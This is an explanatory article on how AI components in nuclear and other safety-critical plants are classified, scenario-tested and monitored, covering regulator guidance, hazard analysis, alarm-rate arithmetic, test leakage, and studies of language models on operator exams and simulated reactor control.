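# Scenario testing and behavioural monitoring of AI systems in safety-critical plants

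## What AI does in safety-critical plants and how those plants are kept safe

A safety-critical plant is an industrial installation whose failure could kill people or poison land and water. Examples include nuclear power stations, refineries and chemical works that hold large amounts of toxic or flammable material. Operators of these plants have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to search documents, read sensor data, inspect welds and advise staff, and laboratories are testing it for controlling equipment. People need to know how such a system behaves before they rely on it, including in situations its designers did not foresee. Scenario testing gives the system a starting plant state and a sequence of events, faults and human actions to see how it responds. Behavioural monitoring continues to check the system once it is in service. Nuclear regulators have written more about these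 subjects than regulators of other process plants have, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear practice.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC), defines AI as a range of technologies that learn from data or experience to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence. The AI component of a system is the learned part, such as a neural network or a language model. The rest of the system consists of conventional software, instruments and people, whose failings engineers have studied for decades.

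### Control, protection and defence in depth

A control system keeps quantities such as the water level in a boiler at the values operators want. It continuously measures each quantity, compares it with the desired value, and adjusts a valve or the speed of a pump. A protection system also measures quantities such as pressure and temperature, but it acts only when one of them crosses a fixed limit, by shutting the process down. To shut down a nuclear reactor, it drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, which stop the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers call this a reactor trip.

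A fault in a control system is usually noticeable because the plant uses the system constantly and the boiler level, for example, starts to drift, but a fault in a protection system can stay hidden until the plant needs it. Operators therefore test protection systems on a schedule, and designers keep them simple and build them with several separate channels, so that, for example, any two out of four can trigger the shutdown. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC use the reactor protection system as their example of automation, meaning action by preset rules. They contrast automation with autonomy, the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

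Neither system has to be perfect, because plants use defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection arranged so that safety never depends on just one. In a pressurised water reactor, for example, hot water from the core boils a second circuit of water in steam generators, and the steam drives a turbine. If a faulty vibration sensor stops the turbine, the control system opens valves that send the steam past it into the condenser. If the reactor is at high power, the protection system also trips the reactor, which stops the chain reaction. Radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first, so auxiliary pumps feed the steam generators to carry that heat away. If those pumps fail, emergency systems can inject water into the reactor itself. Throughout, physical barriers enclose the radioactive material: the ceramic fuel pellets,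 the sealed metal tubes around them, the steel vessel and pipes of the reactor circuit, and the containment building. There is also an emergency plan for the area outside the site.

A chemical reactor whose contents give off heat has a similar but shorter chain: cooling control, a high-temperature alarm, a trip that cuts off the feed, a relief valve and a wall to contain a spill.

The strength of the arrangement comes from multiplication. If an initiating event such as a turbine trip happens *f* times a year, and three layers fail with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ on each occasion, the frequency of an accident is

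*F* = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

provided that the layers fail independently. With one trip a year and layers that each fail once in a hundred occasions (round numbers, for illustration), an accident comes once in a million years. A common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent units fail for one shared reason, breaks the proviso. If a single flaw, present on one occasion in a hundred, disables two of the three layers together, the figure worsens to once in ten thousand years. The three regulators see the same potential in AI systems that operators install at several reactors, since one fault in the model would be present at every site.

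### What AI does in these plants in late 2026

*Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, found little AI in nuclear plants, mostly in applications with no safety role. The technology has since spread widely. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered for nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and accepted for most.

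The products in question are mostly assistants that search records and help with paperwork. According to the *Spectrum* article, the language models of the two suppliers it discusses, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, report to humans and do not operate the plant, for example by moving valves or starting pumps. The article qualifies this with "so far", so it describes only present practice.

Atomic Canyon's Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) became available to the whole US nuclear fleet in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists the company's partners as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Nuclear Energy Institute. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one part of NIVA that answers plain-language questions from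 regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another that finds records of past events by meaning, whereas older search tools matched keywords. In both, retrieval software that Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC material selects relevant records, and a language model writes an answer from them. Atomic Canyon (2026) adds that the answers cite the source records, so an engineer can check each answer against them.

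A third part would deal more directly with equipment. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an EPRI presentation to an NRC symposium, describes a troubleshooting module that would help staff draw up plans for degraded components. Austin's schedule had the module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

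Some operators also have their own AI assistants. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, had Atomic Canyon's search software on site from late 2024. The software was meant to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. The American Nuclear Society's *AI at work* describes assistants that Southern Nuclear built to gather information for maintenance planners and technicians. Other software sorts the defect reports that staff file. It is harder to establish how well these tools work, because much of the published praise comes from the people who make or bought them. A September 2025 note in the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* says that nuclear AI products lack standard benchmarks. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory had agreed to build one, which is useful, though it means that a vendor helps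 design the test.

AI is also used to analyse images and measurements. ScottMadden, a consultancy and so not a disinterested source, lists weld imaging and inspection, along with reactor core planning, among the uses with the best evidence of lasting value. In anomaly detection, a model learns what normal sensor readings look like and flags departures that may precede an equipment failure. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish regulator, lists anomaly detection among the main uses but notes that developers tailored most earlier applications to specific, detailed scenarios. A detector that works well on the faults its developers anticipated may not help with others.

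AI can advise operators, a role between monitoring a plant and controlling it. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined PRO-AID, a fault-diagnosis program, with generative AI that explains the diagnosis in plain language, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Nuclearn (2026) plans decision support for operators that would use data from training simulators. Both are still some way from use in a working control room.

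AI control of plants is still being researched and tested, and none of the plants in the examples above is run by AI. POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia are working on PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of an autonomous, AI-driven reactor. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes an international symposium in December 2025 at which a US Department of Energy official and other speakers looked forward to AI that designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants.

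### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

A search assistant and an AI-driven reactor need different amounts of testing. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort uses of AI into four regions, based on how much harm a failure of the AI could do and how much the AI decides without a person.

| Region | Effect of an AI failure on safety | Who decides | A use that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | A person, with help from the AI | Searching records of past events |
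| Two | Minimal or none | The AI, with supervision or little human involvement | Raising a fire alarm from camera images in an auxiliary building |
| Three | Could be significant | A person, who can check the output first | Helping to design a safety system |
| Four | Could be significant | The AI, perhaps too fast for a person to check | AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

The uses in regions three and four are the regulators' own examples. The fire camera also comes from their paper, though they discuss it for another reason. An operator might be tempted to reuse a model from an auxiliary building in a room full of safety equipment, where conditions differ. Reusing it there would probably also move the camera from region two to region four, because when the model misses a fire, it produces no output for anyone to check.

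A use can change region even when the software stays the same. If an engineer asks NIVA about a pump's history out of curiosity, that use is in region one. The same question is in region three if the pump belongs to an emergency cooling system and the answer affects how it is maintained. Muhlheim and colleagues similarly concluded that which US legal rules apply depends on what the AI is for, and very little on what the technology is called.

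In region three there is time to check the AI's output, but an error that nobody finds could still significantly affect safety, so the three regulators ask for a robust verification process. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that TerraPower, the company behind the Natrium reactor project in Wyoming, uses AI to check its plans and designs. This would be a region-three use wherever those plans cover safety systems. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory who uses AI to draft safety documents, told the newspaper that it gets him 70 to 90 per cent of the way, and that the expert must examine the result and is responsible for it. The draft does not indicate which parts still need work.

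In region four, that check may be impossible in the time available, so either the AI has to work properly or more robust systems have to contain its failure. The regulators say some consequences may be so severe that an operator would find it very hard to justify using AI at all. They present the model as one way to think about risk, and it does not quantify that risk. Their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

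An AI system in region one or two can affect safety even when it appears to have no safety role. The regulators give the example of an operator that uses AI to analyse maintenance data from the turbine plant and decide whether some maintenance items can be dropped. The turbine generates electricity and has no safety role, but less maintenance can cause more spurious turbine trips, and, as in the chain described earlier, a turbine trip can cause a reactor trip. Every reactor trip requires the protection system and the pumps that remove decay heat to work. In the formula for *F*, the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₃ stay the same, but if *f* rises from one trip a year to three, the accident frequency triples.

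Each of the AI's recommendations may be sensible for the part it concerns, but the damage appears later in a different system, as a rise in the rate of trips that cannot be detected from one or two trips. Testing this AI component only on its predictions of turbine wear will miss the effect that matters to safety.

### Why a learned component differs from conventional plant software

Engineers write conventional plant software from a specification, which sets out what the program must do in each condition. A reviewer can compare the two and trace requirements to the code that implements them. Such software still has faults, and specifications have gaps, but a reviewer has a fair chance of finding them.

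Developers train a neural network instead of writing its behaviour in this way. They collect examples, choose a type of model and a measure of error, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until the error on the examples is small. The examples closely constrain the model's answers only for inputs that resemble many of them, but the model gives answers for other inputs too. A model that inspects one type of metal weld will also give verdicts on another type, and the three regulators caution that its fitness for the new task depends heavily on the data its developers used to train and test it.

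The regulators point out that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional system and readily notice when one malfunctions, often by comparing one instrument with another. Inspecting an AI component often does not give operators the same understanding, because many are black boxes that give the user little information about how an input led to an output. An operator may then second-guess the AI even when it is right, or trust it completely and stop checking, in which case the operator no longer acts as a backup. Håkansson and Blackett also name the black-box problem as an obstacle to the acceptance of these methods in nuclear safety.

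A model can produce wrong outputs if its training data is incomplete, biased or inaccurate, or if live inputs are very different from that data. This is a particular problem for safety-critical plants because a well-run plant produces few examples of the serious faults that are most important for a model to recognise. Simulators can supply more examples, but they include only the physics and faults that people built into them.

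The regulators still see a place for AI. They give the example of workers who handle hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. If AI took over the handling, the added risk to the cabinet might be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid. Where the stakes are higher, they suggest pairing the AI with the simplest adequate technology, such as a conventional system that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits. Confidence must then come from the whole arrangement, because they think testing alone cannot provide it for most AI systems.

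The people who must do or assess this work start before the AI component is installed and continue for as long as it is in use. They define its task and limits, test it against scenarios drawn from hazard analysis and past events, and search for scenarios that nobody has identified. Then they try it out on live plant data without acting on its outputs. Once the plant relies on it, they monitor its inputs and outputs, maintain the model as equipment and data change, investigate errors by the component or its users, and share the findings with other plants that may be running the same model.

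## Defining the AI's task and testing it against anticipated scenarios

The work starts with a written statement of what the AI component is supposed to do, because without one nobody can judge whether its answers are right. "Use AI to monitor the feedwater system" is too vague. A usable statement specifies the inputs, the output, who acts on it, and what still protects the plant when the output is wrong or missing.

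In an invented example, a detector at a pressurised water reactor checks for faulty sensors in the feedwater system, the pumps and pipes that supply water to the steam generators. It reads 200 sensors of flow, pressure, temperature and water level, and once a minute it classifies each reading as sound or faulty. About four real faults occur in a year, and the plant requires the detector to miss fewer than one fault in ten. When it detects a fault, an alarm naming the sensor appears on a maintenance engineer's screen. The detector cannot move a valve or change a setting, and the control and protection systems work as they did before it was installed.

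The control system needs readings from these sensors to hold the water level in the steam generators, and the reactor trips if the level falls too far. Engineers also calculate the reactor's heat output mainly from the flow and temperature of the feedwater. If a flow meter drifts low, the calculated power is also too low, and operators may unknowingly run the reactor above its licensed power.

### What RegLab #1 concluded about a similar system

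The detector's purpose follows a use case that regulators and operators have already examined together in the International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab), coordinated by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA). In RegLab, regulators, operators and suppliers work through a new technology early in its deployment. A pilot looked at AI that plans maintenance and AI that writes safety documents, according to OECD NEA (2025), and the first full cycle, RegLab #1, examined monitoring. OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the two-day workshop in Toronto in October 2025, where about 30 participants considered AI that watches real-time data from many sensors for departures from expected behaviour.

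The use case had four aims: to detect plant faults early, to manage risk as it changes, to schedule maintenance by risk, and to justify running closer to the plant's operating limits. The invented detector has only the first aim. If it misses a fault, the plant is no worse off than it would be without one, provided that technicians keep up their usual calibrations. If technicians calibrate less often because of the detector, or the plant runs nearer to a limit, a missed fault leaves the plant less protected than it was before, and the same software would need much stronger evidence.

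According to OECD NEA's 2026 *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the participants considered explainable AI essential for a safety justification, but insufficient by itself where the safety implications are high. They wanted justifications that included numbers and that an auditor could check. The detector could meet this by showing, with each alarm, the predicted reading and the neighbouring sensors used to predict it. This helps an engineer reject a false alarm but not find a missed fault, because a missed fault triggers no alarm.

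The participants also asked for data assurance, meaning evidence that the data are high quality, well governed and representative, not just plentiful. For the detector, ten years of readings taken once a minute from 200 sensors come to about a billion values, but they contain only about forty real faults, and perhaps fewer with a reliable record of when the fault began.

For high-stakes decisions the participants fell back on defence in depth. One option, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports, was for fixed rules or a physics model to corroborate the AI's output. Another was to use the AI only as a second analysis alongside conventional methods. For a feedwater flow meter, the physics can be as simple as a water balance on one steam generator:

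feedwater in = steam out + water drained off + change in stored water

If the feedwater meter reads 500 kilograms a second while 510 leave as steam and 5 through the drain, and the stored water stays constant, the meter appears to read 15 kilograms a second (about 3 per cent) too low. This mass balance cannot show whether the feedwater meter or the steam meter is at fault, and its own error hides small drifts. But it gives the engineer a reason, independent of the neural network, to believe or doubt an alarm.

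RegLab #1 used a hypothetical use case and a mock safety case, so its conclusions are based on the judgement of informed people rather than a trial. The report recommended working groups on topics including standards for verifying and validating AI, but for now a plant has to write much of its own standard.

### Writing the operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of plant states, inputs and uses for which the plant has approved the AI component. Other industries call it the operational design domain. The RegLab participants suggested tight boundaries that stop an AI application from operating beyond the conditions of its training. The detector's envelope might read:

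- **Plant states:** reactor power from 30 to 100 per cent, steady or changing, including the loss of one feedwater pump. Start-up, shutdown and refuelling are outside.
- **Inputs:** at least 190 of the 200 sensors sending data less than a minute old, with the same sensor types, ranges and positions as in the training data.
- **Uses:** telling maintenance engineers which sensor to check. The plant does not use the detector as a reason to calibrate less often, or to guide operators during an accident.

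A simple program can check most of the first two lines using plant data. It could not check "normal operation", because people can disagree about whether the plant was operating normally at a given time. The envelope should also state what happens outside it. In this case, the detector gives no verdict, the screen shows this, and technicians fall back on regular calibration and comparing one channel with another.

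A combination of conditions can be new to the model even when each quantity lies within its range in the training data. For example, the training data may include operation at 40 per cent power, operation with one pump out of service, and very warm cooling water, but never all three at once. Engineers can count the hours of training data for each combination, and either exclude those with few hours from the envelope or test them more.

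### Finding hazardous failures with HAZOP and STPA

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s for pipes and vessels. A small team takes each flow in a design, states what the designers intend, and applies a fixed set of guide words to that intention, such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than". "More flow" into a tank, for example, may overfill it. For each deviation, the team works out what could cause it, where it would lead and how anyone would notice. The method also applies to an AI component because data and alarms are flows too.

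| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A sensor fails and no alarm appears | Operators keep using a wrong reading | Faults of every type and several sizes |
| More | Dozens of alarms appear within a minute | The engineer ignores all of them, including a real one | A feedwater pump trips while every sensor is healthy |
| Late | The alarm appears a day after the fault | The plant may spend that day above its licensed power | Drifts of different speeds |
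| Other than | The alarm names a healthy sensor | A technician removes the good sensor and keeps the bad ones | Two of three neighbouring sensors drift together |
| Part of | Data arrive from only half the sensors | The detector judges on old values | A data link freezes |

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control of a whole system (*RL-STPA*, 2026). Older methods look for chains of component failures. In STPA, analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they look for ways it could be unsafe, work out why each might happen, and turn the findings into safety requirements.

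*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to consider for each action: somebody fails to take it, takes it when it causes a hazard, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or takes it for the wrong duration. The feedwater detector controls no equipment, so the actions to examine belong to the people who read its alarms. One of them is disconnecting a suspect sensor:

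- A technician leaves a drifting flow meter connected because no alarm has appeared.
- A technician disconnects a healthy sensor after a false alarm.
- A technician disconnects a faulty level sensor while a second one is already out for testing, which leaves too few channels.
- A technician repairs a sensor and forgets to reconnect it for several weeks.

In the third case the detector is right and the technician does what the alarm suggests, yet the plant is less safe afterwards. A test that scored only the alarms would record a success. The analysis therefore leads to a requirement that the screen also show which related sensors are out of service, and to a scenario in which one of them is. The first case leads to a requirement that the screen show the time of the last judgement, because a silent detector may mean that 200 sensors are healthy or that the data link froze an hour ago, and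 the engineer cannot otherwise tell which.

If the analysis leads designers to add a warning or another controller, they have to repeat the analysis on the changed system, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025). STPA looks at worst cases and assigns no probabilities, so it is good at finding scenarios but little help in ranking them. It is also harder to apply inside a learned component. *RL-STPA* notes that the steps map clearly onto engineered parts but need reinterpretation for a neural network, because analysts cannot trace an unsafe output to a broken part of the network as they can trace low flow to a blocked valve.

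### Setting limits for misses and false alarms

The detector gives each sensor a score every minute and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Anyone who has seen the test results can usually find a threshold, or a definition of "fault", that lets the detector pass. The plant should set both before the first test.

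To apply a limit of "fewer than one fault in ten" missed, the plant must define a fault and a miss. It might count a fault when a reading differs from the true value by more than 2 per cent of the sensor's range, and a miss when no alarm naming that sensor follows within four hours. A correct alarm after five hours would then count as a miss. At four faults a year, a detector exactly at the limit would miss one fault every two and a half years. The forty faults on record may not be enough to test whether a detector meets the limit, and the number needed must be calculated statistically.

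An overall miss rate can also hide poor detection of the faults that matter most. Suppose that 36 of the 40 recorded faults were sudden failures and four were slow drifts in the flow meters behind the power calculation. A detector that caught every sudden failure but missed three of the four drifts would have an overall miss rate of 7.5 per cent and pass. A separate miss-rate limit for those flow meters would prevent this.

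The limit on false alarms comes from how many the maintenance staff can investigate. The detector makes 200 × 1,440 = 288,000 judgements a day, or about 105 million a year. A detector that was right about healthy sensors 99.9 per cent of the time sounds excellent, but it would be wrong about 288 times a day. If the staff can look into one false alarm a month, the permitted rate is

12 ÷ 105,000,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷

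or about one in nine million judgements. Even then, the plant would see about twelve false alarms a year and four real ones, so three alarms out of four would be false. This arithmetic treats each wrong judgement as a separate alarm. In practice a wrong judgement tends to persist, because one minute's data look much like the next, so the plant should count an unbroken run of alarms on one sensor as a single alarm. Engineers may later adjust the alarm limits in service, but they should not do so to rescue a failed test.

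### Building the scenario catalogue

Engineers in the nuclear industry had to choose test scenarios for AI long before neural networks became common. In the 1990s, the NRC and EPRI paid for a project on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules based on specialists' knowledge. In a 1995 report from that project, *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, Mirsky, Hayes and Miller collected data on 39 validations of nuclear software and found no standard, regulation or guideline for how many scenarios to use, or of what type. They proposed a ranking that put the types they called "plant" and "test" first and scenarios tied to regulatory concerns last, with a further type that reused trusted scenarios after a change to the software. Their rules worked when they tried them on two expert systems, but an experienced nuclear engineer still had to make the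 final choice of scenarios.

Mirsky and colleagues thought the same scenarios would serve for AI and conventional software, because a scenario tests what a system does regardless of how it works inside. That is still true, but they assumed that other tests had come first. Reviewers had examined an expert system's rules and tested it outside its intended range before it reached the scenarios. Reviewers cannot read a neural network the way they read an expert system's rules, so they have to rely more on the scenarios.

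A catalogue for the feedwater detector would draw on several kinds of record. One kind covers design-basis events, the faults and accidents that designers must show the plant can withstand, such as a loss of feedwater. Mirsky and colleagues counted about 20 typical ones in US safety reports. These events stress the plant most, but most of them are rare and severe, whereas a sensor usually drifts during normal operation.

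Probabilistic risk assessment adds up the frequencies of many possible accident sequences, each calculated by the kind of multiplication that gives *F*, the accident frequency. It shows in which sequences a wrong feedwater reading would contribute most to the risk. Such assessments cover equipment failures and human errors, but they usually don't include errors by operators misled by an AI component unless someone adds them.

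Reports of past events at this and other plants add faults with messy details that analysts tend not to think of, such as a technician reconnecting two sensors the wrong way round, but they include only faults that somebody noticed. The list of operating modes adds scenarios outside the envelope, such as start-up, in which the detector should abstain.

The catalogue also needs to include failures of the AI component, such as a crash or a frozen output. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that AI in safety systems would need tests of software malfunction and fail-safe design, and perhaps extra testing before operation. The detector is not a safety system, but a crash that looks like normal operation would still mislead the engineer. Before running each scenario, the team writes down its starting state, sequence of events, correct response and pass mark.

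### Thinning the catalogue with pairwise coverage

The catalogue soon becomes too large to run. Just four factors with three values each, such as reactor power, the type of sensor fault, what the plant is doing and the state of the neighbouring sensors, give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, and a fifth would give 243. Pairwise coverage reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors appear together in at least one test. The method relies on software testers' experience that many faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them, and far fewer need a particular combination of four or five.

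Four factors make six pairs of factors, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 54 pairs of values to cover. One scenario covers six of them, so no set smaller than nine can cover them all. Nine are enough:

| Scenario | Reactor power | Sensor fault | Plant condition | Neighbouring sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Slow drift | Steady | All working |
| 2 | 40% | Stuck reading | Power changing | One out for calibration |
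| 3 | 40% | Sudden jump | Feedwater pump trips | One drifting |
| 4 | 70% | Slow drift | Power changing | One drifting |
| 5 | 70% | Stuck reading | Feedwater pump trips | All working |
| 6 | 70% | Sudden jump | Steady | One out for calibration |
| 7 | 100% | Slow drift | Feedwater pump trips | One out for calibration |
| 8 | 100% | Stuck reading | Steady | One drifting |
| 9 | 100% | Sudden jump | Power changing | All working |

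The nine scenarios cover all 54 pairs of values but only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three. One of the missing combinations is a slow drift in a steady plant while a neighbouring sensor also drifts. This may be the hardest case, because two sensors that drift together look like a real change in the water, and a steady plant has no movement to compare them against. An engineer who knows the plant would add this scenario by hand.

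Pairwise coverage reduces the number of variations regardless of their consequences, so the team should keep every design-basis event that bears on the task and cut only variations around it. Every row of the table includes a sensor fault, so the table can reveal missed faults but provides little evidence about false alarms. The tests should also include runs with no fault, especially ones in which a pump trips and many healthy readings change quickly at once.

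Language models may soon write some of the scenarios. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator maker GSE Solutions announced a collaboration in October 2026. Training instructors would describe a scenario in ordinary language, and GSE's simulators would use Nuclearn's AI to create it. Nuclearn also plans to explore large numbers of scenarios for risk and design analysis. The companies gave no test results. Faster writing would make it easier to produce many scenarios, but someone must still check that the simulator runs what the instructor meant and that the stated correct response is correct. If the same language model writes the scenarios and is later tested on them, the test may omit situations the model knows little about.

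### Where to run the scenarios, and what each test bed gets wrong

Recorded plant data reflect the plant's real noise, ageing and odd wiring, but they contain very few faults, and any fault that nobody noticed is counted as healthy behaviour. Many plants also compress their data by saving a new value only when the reading has changed by a set amount. This removes the small fluctuations whose absence would reveal a stuck sensor. Engineers can add artificial faults to old data, but the other recorded readings will not respond to them. If a level sensor in a real plant reads falsely low, the control system sends in more water and other readings change, whereas in the recording the water flow stays the same.

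**Physics codes**, programs that calculate flow, heat and nuclear reactions from equations, do react, and engineers can use them to create thousands of faults that no one would allow at a plant. Their equations simplify the plant, for example by treating the water in a section of pipe as having one temperature. Calculated readings also agree with one another more closely than real ones do. A model can learn to treat any small disagreement as a fault, score very well on calculated data, and then raise frequent false alarms at a plant where healthy sensors disagree slightly.

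**Full-scope simulators** combine a physical model of the whole plant with a replica control room. They show how a crew responds to an alarm, which the unsafe actions in the STPA example depend on. The model has to run in real time, and its builders aim to make it convincing to operators, so they have less reason to reproduce each sensor's noise. Crews also behave differently in a simulator, where they expect something to go wrong, than they do on an uneventful night shift.

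**Test loops** are circuits of real pipes, pumps and instruments, usually much smaller than a plant. Engineers can deliberately break a real sensor and know exactly when it failed. *Argonne helps nuclear industry embrace AI to speed up licensing* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) reports a successful test of the laboratory's fault-diagnosis program, PRO-AID, at the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop. That facility contains liquid sodium, so it suits advanced sodium-cooled reactors, but success there is weak evidence that the program would work on a water system with 200 sensors. Even a water loop has fewer instruments than a plant, and pressure, flow and heat do not all shrink in the same proportion.

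Engineers can estimate part of the gap between simulator and plant by recreating recorded faults in the simulator and comparing the detector's scores on the simulated and recorded versions. If the detector finds nine out of ten simulated drifts but only half of the recorded ones, the simulated result is too optimistic, and the next step is to find out which feature of the simulation made the drifts easier to detect. The gap remains unknown for faults that have not yet occurred at the plant.

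ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) accepts that new technology may temporarily increase uncertainty and notes that AI still has few operational deployments in nuclear installations. It suggests that extra preventive or protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better. For the detector, that could mean more frequent calibrations in the first year, although the plant may have chosen it to reduce them.

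### Keeping the test out of the training data

Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the model during training, so that the score partly measures memory. This happens easily with sensor data. If engineers shuffle ten years of minute-by-minute readings and set aside a random fifth for testing, nearly every test minute has a close neighbour in the training data, often from the same fault on the same sensor. A model that had only memorised those faults would appear to recognise new ones.

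Splitting the data by event prevents this leakage by keeping all the minutes of one fault in the same set, either training or test. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones is better still, since the plant will use the detector on future data. Leakage can also come from choosing the alarm threshold on the test data, or from giving the model repair codes that technicians entered after they had found the fault. If one physics code simulates both the training and the test faults, the model can do well by learning patterns peculiar to that code, so at least some of the tests should come from another source.

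### A language model takes the reactor operator examination

A language model that advises staff has no natural equivalent of a test with 200 sensors and a count of misses. One alternative is to give it a test that people already have to pass. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) used the Generic Fundamentals Examination, a multiple-choice paper on reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components that was part of the US licensing process until the NRC discontinued it in 2022. The study used all fourteen papers from the March sittings of 2015 to 2021, half for pressurised water reactors and half for boiling water reactors, which gave 697 usable questions. A human candidate needed 80 per cent to pass a paper, without rounding up.

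Hwang and colleagues chose Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, because it runs on one workstation with no network connection, which suits plants that are not allowed to send their documents to an outside company. We can therefore infer little from the results about larger models. The unmodified Gemma answered 51.94 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. The researchers then trained it further on 3,577 questions from the NRC's public question banks, with worked explanations from a stronger model, and used software to supply it with relevant passages from US Department of Energy handbooks. The best of the eight configurations passed 8 papers and scored 79.77 per cent overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 76.6 to 82.6. The researchers do not claim that it passes the examination, and they point out that nobody would call a person with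 that record reliably qualified.

Their study is also a useful example of leakage control. The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions in each paper directly from the same public banks, so Hwang and colleagues removed the 711 of the 4,289 bank questions whose wording matched a test question. Exact matching misses reworded questions, so they also measured how closely the 124 scored test questions with no exact match in the banks resembled the training questions. Ninety-three were suspiciously similar, but leaving them out changed the overall score only from 79.77 to 79.80 per cent and the number of passes from eight to nine. They did not check the other 573 test questions for similarity. They had removed exact copies of those from the training data, but close variants may have stayed in, so some inflation remains possible.

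The best configuration performed unevenly, scoring 82.53 per cent on text-only questions and 68.38 per cent on questions with a figure, such as a piping diagram. Before the extra training and without the handbooks, the model did better on questions with figures (71.32 per cent) than on text-only questions (47.24 per cent). The two groups cover different subjects, so the figures alone may not explain the difference, but the overall score is not a reliable guide for an operator who asks an assistant about a diagram. On the 2015 boiling water paper, the best configuration scored 11.3 points below its average for that reactor type, while the unmodified model scored only 3.7 points below its own. The researchers interpret this as a gap in the training questions, and nothing in the model's output alerted the user to it.

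An examination score leaves most of an operator's work untested. The examination papers do not cover the plant's own systems, its technical specifications (the legal limits on how it may run) or its emergency procedures. Human candidates also had to pass a written examination on their own site and an operating test. For people, a good score is reasonable evidence of wider ability, because someone who can work out the pressure in a pipe can usually also notice that a question makes no sense, or admit to not knowing. A language model may be able to do the calculation without being able to do the other two. The multiple-choice format gives the same mark for a right answer whether the reasoning is sound or faulty, and it does not measure whether the model is confident only when it should be.

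A better test for an AI adviser would use the scenario catalogue. Testers would give the model the plant's actual readings and procedures, some of them missing or contradictory, and check whether it finds the right procedure and identifies what cannot be determined from the information given. They would need to search separately for ways someone could deliberately mislead the model.

### A language model moves the control rods

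In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a model's actions rather than its answers. They trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. Given the current and desired power, the model produced six numbers: a position, a start time and a speed for each of two banks of control rods. A physics code called KOMODO then calculated the result. A run succeeded if the final power was close enough to the target, regardless of which rod movements the model had chosen.

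The researchers trained versions of the AI on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each on 2,000 new runs. The share of runs that ended within 5 per cent of the target rose with the number of examples, from 36.9 to 83.9 to 97.4 per cent. The share within 1 per cent rose from 6.0 to 26.2 to 92.0 per cent. The version trained on 100,000 examples never missed by more than 10 per cent. A simple rule with six fixed settings, which the researchers tuned for comparison, came within 5 per cent in 75.8 per cent of runs, though they acknowledge that modern control methods would be a harder test.

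Almost all of the failures occurred when the model moved both rod banks at the same time. It did this in 75 of the 2,000 runs and succeeded in only 23 of them. The model succeeded in every medium and large change of power but in only 86 per cent of the small ones. Small changes were the least reliable, although someone who saw only the overall success rate of 97.4 per cent would expect them to be the safest.

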